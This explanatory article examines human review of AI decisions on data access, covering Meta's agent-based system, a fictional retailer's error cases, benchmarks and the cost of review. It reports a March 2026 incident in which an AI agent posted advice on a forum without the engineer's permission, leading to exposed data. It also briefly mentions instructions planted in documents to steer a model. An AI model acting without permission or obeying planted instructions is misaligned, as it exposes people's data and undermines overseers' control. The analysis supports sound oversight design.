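# Human review of AI decisions about data access in large organizations

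## How large organizations decide who may use which data

In human review of AI decisions about data access, people check what an automated system decides or proposes about who in an organization may use which data. This is part of access control, the area of computer security concerned with who may use files, tables and services. Software has enforced access rules for decades, but people wrote the rules and judged the requests that the rules did not settle. Some organizations now give part of that judging to a large language model or to an agent (software that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps).

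An access request is a request by a person or a software agent to use particular data, usually for a stated purpose. A marketing analyst might ask to read the table of customer purchases to plan a campaign, and a forecasting program might ask for the same table every night. The data owner, the person or team responsible for the data set, normally decides who may use it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a system in which owners set a policy on who may perform which operations on their data, and in what context. Software then checks each request against the policy. The requester can be a program, as long as it acts on behalf of a person or organization with the authority to do the same thing.

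### Lists, roles and attributes

The simplest policy is a list of names attached to each file or table. The owner decides once whether to add each person, and that decision stands until somebody revisits it. Hu and colleagues point out that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries. The usual remedy is a periodic access review, in which managers or data owners check the access people already have and confirm or revoke it.

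Role-based access control grants access by job rather than by name. Administrators give each user one or more roles and attach privileges to each role, so a Manager can open different data from an Analyst. When a request arrives, the software checks whether the user's role covers the operation. People make all the judgements beforehand, when the owner decides what each role may do and when somebody assigns the role. NIST argues that this method is practical because specifying every user on every system is costly and prone to error, while roles follow the organization's existing structure.

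In attribute-based access control, the policy writer can base access on any number of facts about the requester, the data or the circumstances, such as the time of day or the requester's location. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* illustrates this with a hospital. Nancy Smith is a nurse practitioner in the cardiology department, and the owner of a folder of heart patients' medical records writes a rule that all nurse practitioners in cardiology can view them. The rule gives Smith access even if the owner has never heard of her. A nurse practitioner who joins cardiology next month gets access as soon as the hospital records her post and department, without any change to the rule.

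Roles work badly when a decision depends on several facts at once. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that require recent training in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and perhaps a particular location. An administrator who has only roles must create a separate one for trained nurses at each site. Practitioners call this growth in the number of roles "role explosion". Rules based on attributes handle such cases easily, but someone has to keep the attributes correct. *LLMAC* (2026), a proposal to base access decisions on a language model, lists the complexity of managing attributes in large systems among the drawbacks of attribute-based access control.

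### The requests that rules leave over

Even a perfect set of roles and attributes cannot settle every request, because the same person may properly use the same table for one purpose and not for another. *Data Product MCP* (2026), which describes a system for querying company data in plain language, gives an example. A user who already has access to the customer data asks for a file of the company's top customers for a luxury email campaign. A role check would allow the query, but the system blocks it because the terms attached to the data do not allow marketing outreach.

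Computer scientists have been trying to include the purpose of data use in access rules for about twenty years. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) reviews these attempts, including work from 2005 that arranged purposes in a hierarchy and authorized users for particular purposes. Later researchers replaced the hierarchy with a graph, equated purposes with business processes, or used formal planning methods to test whether a sequence of actions fits a purpose.

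These schemes can determine whether a table may be used for marketing, but much less easily whether a given request is for marketing. A job title comes from personnel records and a sensitivity label comes from whoever classified the table, but a purpose usually comes from the requester, in a sentence or two of free text. Somebody has to judge whether the stated purpose is believable and whether it requires the data. Engineers at Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, say business needs are hard to model analytically because they often depend on the context and the task. They give this as their reason for trying language models here.

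Software agents also need access to data. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* treats an agent as a single run of a single task, such as reconciling two ledgers. The run may need broad access, but only for that task and only while it lasts. A standing role that covers everything the agent might ever do leaves it with far too much access once the task ends.

Any check of purpose at the moment of a request has limits. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows what an agent may do. According to the paper, the certificate supports one bounded decision but does not prove that later uses of the data will respect the purpose.

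### Wrongful grants and wrongful denials

A decision about access can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful grant gives someone access they should not have, as when the analyst with the email campaign gets the customer file. A wrongful denial refuses someone access they should have, as when a cardiology nurse cannot open the record of the patient in front of her.

Denying access to data can create security risks, too. *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Meta's systems, argues that friction is a security risk because people use workarounds when the governed route is slower. For example, an analyst who cannot get access to a table may ask a colleague to email an extract, leaving a copy that no system controls.

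Both definitions also need a standard for what the decider should have done. Written policy provides part of that standard. When a decision depends on how the data will be used, the rest comes from the considered judgement of someone who knows the data, and that person can also be wrong. Any error rate for a model in this field therefore measures how often the model disagrees with a person.

### Where the model stands and when a person looks

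A model can have one of three roles in a decision about data access. It may only recommend, giving a person a proposal with reasons and leaving the decision to them. It may decide subject to confirmation, so that its decision takes effect only after a person approves it. Or it may decide alone. A person can say no in either of the first two cases, but confirming a decision requires less work, because the reviewer only has to find no objection rather than reach a decision. A hurried reviewer can easily start treating recommendations the same way.

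Microsoft's Access Review Agent, a tool for periodic access reviews, is a clear example of a system that recommends decisions. For each item of access, it proposed approval or denial with a short justification, talked the reviewer through it in a chat window, and submitted the final decision under the reviewer's identity. A fixed scoring method produced the recommendations from signals such as whether the user had signed in, whether similar users had the same access, and whether the person's employment had ended. A language model only wrote the explanations and ran the chat. The tool could handle at most 35 decisions in a review. Microsoft never took it past public preview and announced that it would remove the preview on March 27, 2026, citing customer feedback without describing it. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), an independent tracker, recorded the deletion of the tool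 from Microsoft's governance documentation on April 1.

Other vendors combine the positions. Lumos' *Get Started with Agentic Access Reviews* describes an agent that proposes acceptance or rejection to the reviewer, or makes no proposal when it lacks information. Salesforce recommends using a risk score to determine whether a request is approved automatically, approved conditionally or escalated from the automated system to a person. These vendors' descriptions explain how such products should work but contain no evidence of how well they perform.

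The timing of human review matters as much as what the model does. Review before access can prevent a wrongful grant, but it makes the requester wait. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), on automated systems that build and release software, observes that identity establishes who is asking but not why. It proposes adding a person's signed approval, which the access software reads as part of the request. In its example, a release manager approves an emergency patch at 21:05, and the approval expires at 03:00 the next morning.

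Review after access relies on records of the system's decisions and on the access log, which shows who used which data and when. It does not delay the requester, but a reviewer who finds a wrongful grant can only end the access and deal with what has already happened. A periodic access review happens even later, often long after anyone remembers why the access seemed necessary. It covers only access that people still hold, so it does not include requests the system refused.

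The model's role in a decision about data access limits when people can review that decision. A person who has to confirm the decision reviews it before access is granted, but when the model decides alone, people can review the decision only afterwards.

### One request through Meta's data warehouse

Meta has described such a system in more detail than most companies have. Its teams use a data warehouse, a store of tables, for analytics and machine learning. The company used to organize access in a hierarchy, with tables at the bottom and teams and larger units above them, and it used roles that matched this hierarchy. Access decisions stayed local, and members of closely related teams could get access. Engineers found data by asking teammates or reading other people's code. In August 2025, Meta's engineers wrote that this became harder to sustain as people and AI systems drew on data from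 distant parts of the company.

Their design has two agents, one for the person who wants data and one for the data owner. To explain how the system infers purpose, the engineers give an example in which an alert wakes an employee at midnight to deal with a failed pipeline, a program that produces tables. She tries to look at a few rows of another team's table, and the warehouse blocks her.

The user's agent starts with the details of the blocked attempt, which show who tried to open which table. It consists of three specialized agents and a fourth that routes work among them. The first suggests ways to avoid the restriction, such as using a less restricted table or rewriting the query to leave out the sensitive columns. The second arranges low-risk exploration of a small amount of data, which Meta calls partial data preview. The third drafts a formal permission request and negotiates it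 with the owner's agent. The midnight repair needs only a few rows, so the preview is the natural choice.

The agent must then identify the purpose of the access. An employee can declare one by taking on a role that goes with a task, but here the system infers it from her profile, the form of her query, and her recent activity across code changes, tasks, posts, incident records, dashboards and documents. Meta's engineers conclude that access after such an alert is "likely related" to the repair. That is a sensible guess, but the evidence is circumstantial, since an employee who is on call and also curious about an acquaintance's data would leave much the same records.

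The owner's agent then identifies which tables and columns the query touches and fetches their descriptions. It also fetches the owner's standard operating procedure, which describes how the team handles access and is drawn from rules, wiki pages and past interactions. The agent checks the query's structure too, such as whether it aggregates rows or takes a random sample. An average over a million customers exposes less about each customer than a list does. A language model then produces a decision and the reasoning behind it.

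Two controls do not depend on the model's judgement. Meta gives each employee a daily data budget based on how much data that person typically accesses. A rule-based risk calculation also checks the model's output to guard against attacks on the agent and malfunctions in it. The budget usefully limits how much data an employee can see through the preview in a day, but it does not check whether a particular grant was right, so an employee could still see ten rows about the wrong person without exceeding it.

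After the decision, the system stores the query, the agents' processing traces, the context and the outcome. Data owners can use a tool to review decisions and give feedback, which the engineers use to update their evaluation. The evaluation replays real past requests every day to detect whether a change has made the system worse. The engineers matched these requests with the requesters' activities, profiles and queries.

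The human role depended on the route. For formal permission requests, Meta kept a human in the loop for oversight, and its engineers expected the agents to become more autonomous over time. They do not say whether that person approved every request or only supervised, so it is unclear whether this was confirmation in the sense above. For the preview, they describe no human approval between the model's decision and access to the data. The model decides within its limits, and owners can review the result afterwards.

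At Meta, one part of the owner's agent also proactively configures access rules for the team. A mistake in a rule would affect every request decided under it, and an owner who reviews the agent's individual decisions might never notice the mistake.

### What Meta has reported about results

In a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, Uday Ramesh Savagaonkar, one of the two speakers, gave an overall recall of 90%, with 73% for acceptances and 100% for rejections. These figures are from the trade outlet PPC Land, which quoted the talk. The engineers' accompanying written account, from August 2025, mentions that they measure accuracy and recall but gives no values, and the page for the talk has no figures either.

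Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a system identifies correctly. According to PPC Land, the evaluation data included past human decisions, so the figures most naturally mean that the system accepted 73% of the requests that people had accepted and rejected every request that people had rejected. If so, the system wrongly granted no requests in the test. The other 27% of requests that people had accepted would be wrongful denials if the system refused them, but only delays if it sent them to a person, and the quoted sentence does not specify which it did.

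If the overall figure of 90% is the share of all test requests on which the system agreed with people, and *a* is the share that people had accepted, then 0.73*a* + 1.00(1 − *a*) = 0.90, so *a* is about 0.37. On that reading, people had rejected nearly two thirds of the test requests, and the system accepted about 27% of the total (0.73 × 0.37). PPC Land reports instead that 73% of users gained immediate access and that data owners' workload fell by the same percentage. The quoted sentence supports neither claim, because the 73% covers only requests that people had accepted, and a result on past requests does not measure workload.

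The 100% result also calls for some caution, because nobody outside Meta can tell how much it proves without knowing how many rejected requests the test included. A system that wrongly grants one in a thousand such requests would probably handle a few dozen without an error. The test also counts it as a success when the system approves an improper request that a data owner once approved.

By June 2026 Meta's public description had moved further towards automatic decisions. Mangtani and colleagues write that previously, when an agent was denied permission, the session stopped and the user filed a ticket and waited hours or days. Now, "where policy permits", a tool triages requests (sorting those the system decides alone from those that need a person), falls back on narrower access, and approves automatically. In the talk abstract *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, Mangtani (2026) calls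 the tool AccessMate and describes it with the phrase "zero-standing-permissions", which implies that agents hold no permanent rights and get access as they need it. A related control can allow or deny access, return only aggregates, or redact part of the data.

This model decides at least some requests alone. Mangtani and colleagues do not state what the policy permits, what share of requests is approved automatically, or whether a person reviews those approvals later. They do give each agent its own identity, so that downstream systems can identify which user invoked it, which agent acted and which policy allowed the action. Anyone reviewing decisions afterwards would need that information, but the researchers list complete attribution across systems as unfinished work.

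Their list of target outcomes also includes shortening access interruptions from hours or days to seconds or minutes, but they report no measured waiting times with it. Neither written account gives an error rate for decisions in live use, the number of requests the system handles, or how often data owners disagreed with decisions they reviewed.

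## Which errors in automated access decisions a person can correct

Whether a reviewer can correct a wrong decision depends largely on what caused it. A manager may notice some errors immediately, but even the most careful reviewer would miss others.

At Brackley, a fictional retailer, employees and software agents make 10,000 access requests a day. A language model decides each one based on the request, the requester's personnel record, the description of the data and the company's written policy.

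### Missing context

A buyer at Brackley asks to see the prices competing suppliers have offered, to prepare for a negotiation. Buyers need those prices, so the model approves. But this buyer resigned on Monday to join one of the suppliers, and his personnel record will not show this until his last day.

The employee's manager would catch the error immediately. The owner of the price table works in another department and probably wouldn't catch it unless she asked around. Human review does little good if the request goes to someone who is unlikely to notice the error.

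If Brackley recorded resignations on the day people gave notice, the model could take them into account, and nobody would need to review requests for that reason. Other facts will never be in a database. A manager may know that a project is about to end, or that an employee has fallen out with the colleague whose records he wants to see.

Missing context also causes wrongful denials. An analyst covering for a colleague on leave asks for the colleague's tables, and the model denies the request because her record still shows her usual duties. She will complain, explain the situation, and get access. Nobody complains about receiving access, so the organization may never discover the buyer's case. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many wrongful grants an organization makes.

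### Ambiguous or conflicting policy

A fraud investigator wants the home addresses of 200 customers who claimed suspicious refunds. One Brackley policy lets the fraud team use customer records "as needed for an investigation". A later policy requires the privacy team's approval before anyone reads home addresses. The model follows the older policy and gives a sensible reason.

A reviewer who sees only that reason will probably agree with it. She needs to see both policies to notice the conflict, and it is easy to show her both because the model had access to them.

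She still can't settle the matter by reading carefully if nobody at Brackley ever decided which policy takes priority. Somebody with authority over both policies has to choose, and two such people might choose differently. Because that person is making policy rather than correcting the model, Brackley should write the decision down so that the same question doesn't come up again in the next fraud investigation.

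### A purpose nobody has asked about before

Brackley records calls to its customer service line. Its policy permits using the recordings for "quality and training", by which the writer meant training staff. A product team asks for 50,000 recordings to train a program that answers the phone in a natural voice. The model matches "training" in the request with "training" in the policy and approves the request.

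Someone who has looked after the recordings for years would see that this request differs from earlier ones, though a new colleague might not. To decide it properly, either would need to know what Brackley told callers about the recordings and whether the program could reproduce a caller's voice. The data owner can find out only by asking a lawyer and the product team, which may take days.

The owner has never handled this purpose before either, so there is no special reason to trust her first reaction. Her advantage is that she can refuse to decide until she has the answers. She loses that advantage if the review screen gives her only two minutes and two buttons.

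### Learning from careless approvals

For years, store managers at Brackley have asked for the company-wide payroll file. The payroll team has always approved these requests, because refusing meant writing an explanation. A model that learns from those decisions will approve the next request too.

If an automated system wrongly lets a store manager see what staff at every store earn, a reviewer from the payroll team will approve the access too, because the request looks normal to them. An auditor from outside the team would do better, because they might ask why the manager of one store needs to know what everyone in the other stores earns. The access log would also help. If only four of the 60 managers who have access to the file have ever opened it, most of them did not need it.

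Organizations tried to learn access decisions from past ones long before language models. In 2013 Amazon released records of its employees' access requests for a public competition to predict whether the company had granted each one. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that researchers built in the following years. Some inferred access decisions from access logs. Another, Deep Learning Based Access Control, trained a neural network directly on facts about users and resources, so nobody had to write policies. Roy and colleagues object that such systems give no reasons a person can read, which makes them hard to audit.

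Language models give reasons for their decisions, but these are of limited help to a reviewer. A model that has picked up the payroll team's habit can also produce a plausible justification for it, such as that store managers need pay data to plan staffing.

Careless approvals also distort any test that treats past decisions as the right answers, as Meta's apparently did. If the payroll team then reviews the model's decisions as carelessly as it made its own, those reviews may become training examples for the model's next version.

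### Requests that are harmless singly but revealing together

In March, an analyst at Brackley gets access to hourly wages to prepare a budget. In April, she asks for hours worked, for a study of staffing. Both requests are reasonable, but she can now multiply the two columns and learn roughly what each of her colleagues earns, which company policy forbids.

The example comes from *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026), which tests programs that turn plain-language questions into database queries. Fei and Yang exclude this kind of leak from their test because it cannot be expressed in ordinary role-based rules. Those rules set which columns a role may read, and here the analyst may read both columns.

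Even a careful reviewer will approve the April request if she sees it on its own. She needs a list of the data the analyst already has, and she needs to know that the two tables identify employees in the same way. Software can produce the list far more reliably than she can from memory. A person who knows the data can then judge what the analyst could learn by combining the tables.

A reviewer can check combinations of tables when a person has access to only a few. Ten tables make 45 possible pairs and 40 make 780, so no reviewer can think through all the combinations. Two colleagues could also have access to one column each and share what they see, and a list of each person's access would not show that.

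### Justifications written to win approval

A Brackley employee asks for the order history of a customer who is his former partner. He writes that he is investigating a complaint, but there is no complaint.

A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so a person who reads only what the model read has no advantage over it. Good reviewers sometimes sense that a story is odd, but it is unwise to rely on this. Exposing a lie requires a fact from another source. If an employee claims to be handling a customer's complaint, software can check whether there is one under that customer's name. If he claims that his manager asked for the work, the reviewer can ask the manager.

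Careful wording used to be weak evidence that someone had thought about a request. Now that agents draft requests, as one does in Meta's system, a persuasive paragraph takes an employee no effort and proves very little. An agent may also overstate an honest employee's need for data without her noticing.

An attacker can place instructions in a document that the model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of the policy. A person may recognize such instructions at once, provided the review screen shows the original text and not just a summary. *LLMAC*, which proposes basing access decisions on a language model, leaves such attacks to future work.

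### When human judgement adds something

A reviewer who sees only the model's input can improve on its decision only by interpreting that input better. She helps much more when she knows a relevant fact that the input lacked, or has the time and authority to find one. It is useful to routinely ask reviewers which fact made them overturn a decision. If the same fact keeps coming up and some system already records it, the organization should add it to the model's input.

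To prevent harm from a wrongful grant, the reviewer must also act before the data is first used, which may be well after the decision. If an employee gets access at nine in the morning for a report that runs at midnight, there are 15 hours in which to withdraw it. But a software agent may read the whole table within seconds of getting access. The harm from a wrongful denial usually grows while the requester waits, so a late correction is still worth making.

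Finally, the reviewer has to make fewer errors than the model on the kind of request in question. Suppose the model gets a share *m* of such requests wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but also overturns a share *h* of the decisions that were right. The error rate after review is then

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*h*.

This is lower than *m* only if *mc* > (1 − *m*)*h*, which means that the reviewer fixes more decisions than she spoils.

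Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends partly on how often the model is wrong. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of the model's errors and overturn 2% of its right decisions. If the model got 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, she would fix 12 errors and introduce about 20, raising the total from 20 to about 28. If it got 100 wrong, she would fix 60 and introduce 18, lowering the total from 100 to 58.

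Error counts treat all errors alike, even though some matter more than others. Brackley might accept delaying 20 analysts to stop 12 improper grants of payroll data. But it should make that choice knowingly, because people can see when a reviewer stops an improper grant, whereas wrongly holding up a request mostly looks like caution.

The resigning buyer is an ideal case for review if his manager sees the request before the buyer opens the price table. In the payroll file case, review achieves nothing if the payroll team does it.

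### The advice that exposed data at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how a person can make the final decision and still let an error through. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and another engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's permission. An employee acted on it and accidentally opened large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

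The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, denied that anyone had mishandled user data.

An employee made the change on the AI agent's advice. The agent did not decide an access request or change any permission itself. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Restricting what agents can do would therefore not have stopped this error.

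Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. Labeling the advice was therefore not enough to prevent the error. One possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, though neither report gives evidence of the employee's state of mind.

According to Clayton, the engineer would have avoided the incident had he "known better, or did other checks". Knowing better is a lot to expect of him. He had probably posted the question himself, and if so, he was looking for advice because he did not know the answer, and was badly placed to judge whether the advice was sound.

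The "other checks" are a fairer demand, because a person can check what a change does without understanding the reasoning behind it. The press accounts do not describe the change, so nobody outside Meta can know exactly which checks were available. For most permission changes, though, the engineer could list who can read the data before and after the change, try it first on a test copy, or ask the data owner. Immediately afterwards, he could try to open the data from an account that should not have access. That last check comes too late to prevent the exposure, but it might have cut it from two hours to a few minutes.

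### How accurate models are in tests

The most impressive figure in this field comes from *LLMAC*, whose model decided 98.5% of test requests correctly. A program generated 10,000 artificial requests for a system in which students hand in homework and review each other's work. The researchers computed the right answer to each request from the system's seven rules. For example, anyone may upload homework, but nobody may grade it until it has at least two reviews. They then used a tenth of the requests to train Mistral 7B, a small language model.

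None of these requests involves a doubtful purpose, conflicting policies or a careless past approval, so an ordinary rule-based program can decide all of them without error.

The test also seems to have been very easy. The model made no errors on six of the seven kinds of request and was right 92.1% of the time on the other, replacing homework. The published scores fit a test of 200 requests in which 26 uploads and three homework replacements should have been allowed and the other 171 requests refused. The model allowed the 26 uploads and refused everything else, so it made three errors and was 98.5% accurate.

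The same counts reproduce the paper's other headline figures. On these counts, the model approved 26 of the 29 requests it should have allowed and refused all 171 it should have refused, for an average recall of 94.8%. All 26 of its approvals and 171 of its 174 refusals were right, for an average precision of 99.1%. The role-based system used for comparison scored 14.5%, the same as it would get by allowing all 200 requests. If this reconstruction is right, a program with the single rule "allow uploads, refuse everything else" would have matched the model.

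Fei and Yang set a harder task, in which the model under test had to write a database query that stayed within a role's permissions, or refuse if the question required forbidden data. The model received the question, a description of the database and the role's permissions. The questions came from three existing collections. For each database, a language model invented plausible job roles with permissions, and people screened the results. This produced 21,502 combinations of a question and a role.

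GPT-5 broke the access rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest collection, 10.5% on the middle one and 17.8% on the hardest. On the middle collection, its rate rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the most challenging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules somewhat less often than GPT-5 on the two harder collections (7.7% and 13.3%), while several small open models broke them in more than half of all cases.

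These percentages are shares of all requests, including those the role was entitled to make. The published scores imply that a little under half of the requests in the easiest collection should have been refused, so GPT-5's 2.6% of all requests could be nearly 6% of the improper ones. In the hardest collection, 17.8% of all requests could be as much as 23% of the improper ones.

GPT-5 wrongly refused far fewer requests (2.0%, 0.7% and 4.5% on the three collections). It leaned towards granting access, while Meta's system apparently leaned towards refusing it in its own test. An organization therefore cannot assume that its system will err in the same direction as another organization's.

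Fei and Yang also found cases in which a model reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a query that broke them. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved those queries. The database would have blocked them, because it can compare the columns in a query with the role's permissions. Software does this check reliably, so a person should not do it by eye.

A second model can also catch some of these errors. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. On the harder of the two data sets, GPT-4o-mini working in a single step refused 76% of the requests it should have refused. The separate check raised this to 95%, although more than a fifth of the refusals were still wrong. But when the instructions included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini's combined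 score for refusals was lower with the check than without it. Longer and more complex policies made all the systems less reliable.

Models also have trouble combining several permissions in OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark set in invented organizations with hierarchies. Klisura and colleagues report that even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules interacted. They criticize most such benchmarks for describing permissions in short text labels rather than as rules a computer can enforce, because a model may do well on them and fail on real data. Their own test and Fei and Yang's use enforceable rules but invented roles. All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well score higher.

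The latest system, from Roy and colleagues, divides each decision among nine agents. The agents that check identity, digital certificates and threats can each refuse a request alone. If none of them refuses, other agents score factors such as data policy and unusual activity, and a formula combines the scores into a decision. On the researchers' own testbed, the system reached 95.0% accuracy, 93.9% precision and 96.3% recall. If precision refers to approvals, about six in every 100 approvals were wrong.

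Roy and colleagues argue that a single compromised agent could at worst block access and could never grant it alone. This safeguard is sensible, but it does not help when every agent lacks the same fact. Brackley's resigning buyer, for example, has a valid identity, a valid certificate and no record of suspicious behaviour.

The tests with clearly defined right answers measure errors that software can often catch. They provide little evidence about the cases where a well-placed person would be most useful, such as the buyer's resignation or the new use of call recordings. Those cases are hard to test because someone would have to establish the right answer to each by hand.

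### Why high accuracy can hide wrongful grants

Suppose 3% of Brackley's 10,000 requests on a normal day are improper, so the model should approve 9,700 and refuse 300. A model with 98.5% accuracy makes 150 errors a day. At the same accuracy, it could let through none of the improper requests if all the errors are wrongful denials, or half of them if all are wrongful grants.

A program that approved everything would be 97% accurate at Brackley. It would also be useless as a control.

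A better measure is the share of improper requests that the model approves. But improper requests are rare, and a random test of 1,000 Brackley requests would contain only about 30. One additional error would move the measured rate by more than three percentage points. Testers can add invented improper requests to enlarge the sample, but people tend to invent obvious ones, while the improper requests that matter in practice come from employees who had some reason to expect approval.

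Live requests also change in response to the system. Once a few employees discover that "urgent customer issue" gets quick approval, the phrase will spread, and many who use it will be honest. A test built from last year's requests doesn't reflect this change, the tables that Brackley created last month, or the team that took over somebody else's work.

Errors in live use can also occur in batches, because if the model misreads one sentence of a policy, it may make the same mistake on every request the sentence applies to. A test with one such request would record a single error, but at Brackley the misreading could produce 40 wrongful grants in a morning. People make mistakes too, but different people are less likely to misread the same sentence in the same way, and one of them may ask a colleague what it means.

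## What it costs to have people review every decision

A company worried about such errors could have a person review every decision before it takes effect. The cost depends on how many requests arrive, how long each review takes and how many people can do it. Meta has not published those figures for its own system, so this section uses Brackley as the example.

Assume the following:

- Employees and software agents make 20,000 access requests each working day.
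- A reviewer needs 10 minutes for each decision.
- Each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews.
- One request in 100 is improper.
- The model grants 5% of improper requests and denies 2% of proper ones.

These figures replace the earlier assumption that Brackley receives 10,000 requests a day, 3% of them improper.

### The daily workload

Reading 20,000 decisions at 10 minutes each takes about 3,333 hours, which is a full day's work for 556 people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) values the time of university officials who sign requests for its genetic data at $59.83 an hour. If we use that as a rough wage for reviewers, Brackley would pay about $199,000 a day, or $50 million over 250 working days, before the cost of benefits, offices and managers.

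The reviewers would be looking through these decisions:

| | Model grants | Model denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper requests | 19,404 | 396 | 19,800 |
| Improper requests | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 19,414 | 586 | 20,000 |

The model is 98% accurate and makes 406 errors a day. Only ten of those errors are wrongful grants, among 19,414 grants in total. A reviewer who reads grants at random comes across a wrongful one about once in 1,941 reviews. Those reviews take her 324 hours, or 54 working days, and cost about $19,400 at the same wage. If she recognizes only half of the wrongful grants she reads, each one she catches costs twice as much.

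Of the day's 586 denials, 396 (68%) are wrong, so a reviewer finds a wrongful denial about every 15 minutes, at a cost of about $15 each. Seventeen reviewers could read all the denials, while reading all the grants would take about 540.

Brackley may still have reason to review grants as well as denials. Many people who are wrongly refused will complain anyway, and wrongly granting access to the payroll file could easily do more than $19,400 of damage. But wrongly granting access to last year's store opening hours would do almost none, and a reviewer who reads grants at random spends as much time looking for that mistake as for the payroll one. Full review before access also delays 19,800 proper requests to give reviewers a chance to stop ten improper ones.

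### Which assumptions matter

The number of reviewers needed depends only on how many requests arrive, how long each review takes and how many hours a reviewer works. Brackley would need 556 reviewers even if the model never made a mistake.

Accuracy does affect how much the reviewers find. Let *p* be the share of requests that are improper, *g* the share of those that the model grants, *d* the share of proper requests that it denies, and *t* the time per review. The average reading time for each wrongful grant is then

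*t* × [*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] / (*pg*).

Since the model grants nearly all requests, this is close to *t*/(*pg*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Reviewers needed | Hours of reading per wrongful grant | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 556 | 324 | 68% |
| 40,000 requests a day | 1,112 | 324 | 68% |
| 5 minutes per review | 278 | 162 | 68% |
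| 3% of requests improper | 556 | 106 | 41% |
| 0.1% of requests improper | 556 | 3,264 | 95% |
| Model grants 20% of improper requests | 556 | 81 | 71% |
| Model grants 1% of improper requests | 556 | 1,617 | 67% |
| Model denies 0.5% of proper requests | 556 | 329 | 34% |

As the model improves, reviewers take longer to find each remaining wrongful grant. If the model granted 1% of improper requests instead of 5%, a reviewer would have to read grants for more than a working year to find a wrongful one.

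The finding that most denials are errors is less certain, because with Brackley's error rates it holds only if fewer than about 2% of requests are improper. Brackley could check it by reading 100 denials, which would take less than 17 hours.

Ten minutes per review may be too low. NIH's *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026) estimates that a signing official at the researcher's institution needs 30 minutes to review a new request for genetic data and 18 minutes to review a renewal. Brackley would need 1,000 reviewers at 18 minutes per review and 1,667 at 30 minutes. NIH based its estimates on simulations, and the estimates exclude the time its own committees later spend on each request. But a request for genetic data is probably longer than most requests inside a company.

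Brackley could save money by allowing one minute per review, which would require only 56 people. But a minute is too short to phone the requester's manager or compare two policies, so reviewers would lose most of their advantage over the model.

### What counts as one request

An organization that wants to use its own numbers in these calculations must first decide what to count. NIH's filing gives an average of 4,430 requests a year for its genetic data, a number Brackley would reach in less than two hours. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2023) puts approved requests to the same database at over 400,000 in five years, or about 80,000 a year.

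The gap may partly reflect a real fall in requests, since NIH reports fewer requesters than in its previous filing and fewer requests from each. But one application can cover many data sets, so counting each data set separately would give a much larger total.

An analyst at Brackley who needs 12 tables for a budget could request them separately or together. Twelve separate reviews take two hours. If a reviewer can judge the whole set in 20 minutes, Brackley saves five sixths of that time, and the reviewer also sees which tables the analyst could combine.

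Some NIH committees have tested something similar in DUOS, a system that compares a proposed study with the limits on the data. According to NHGRI's *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, a committee member can vote once on several data sets with the same limits. In the second phase of the test, the system's results matched full human review 95% of the time. The published summary does not break down the other 5%, so it is unclear how often the system was wrong and how often the committees were.

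### Why delay grows before capacity runs out

A staff of 556 could just about read 20,000 decisions a day, but requesters would wait a very long time because requests arrive irregularly. A reviewer who receives no requests for half an hour cannot use that time on the six that will arrive together after lunch.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests arrive at random and review times vary around an average. In the long run, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

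1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

A reviewer who averages 10 minutes per request can handle six an hour. If three requests arrive each hour, the mean turnaround is 1/(6 − 3) hours, or 20 minutes. At 5.4 requests an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the mean turnaround is 100 minutes, including 10 minutes for the review itself. At 5.94 requests an hour, she is busy 99% of the time and the mean turnaround is nearly 17 hours. If six or more requests arrive each hour, the queue tends to keep growing.

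The mean also hides some much longer waits. At 90% load, one request in ten takes nearly four hours or more.

If Brackley divided its requests evenly among 556 reviewers, each with her own queue, they would be busy 99.9% of the time. The formula gives a mean turnaround of about 208 working hours, or 35 working days. To lower their busy time to 90%, Brackley would need 618 reviewers.

Real turnaround times can be shorter or longer than in this model. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the mean turnaround at 90% load would fall from 100 minutes to 55. A rush of requests every Monday morning would increase the mean. But in any queue with irregular arrivals, reviews will be slow if the organization keeps its reviewers busy all the time.

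### When the reviewer has to know the data

Sharing one queue among reviewers shortens the wait. Ten reviewers with separate queues at 90% load have a mean turnaround of 100 minutes. If the same ten people take requests from one queue, mean turnaround falls to about 17 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog.

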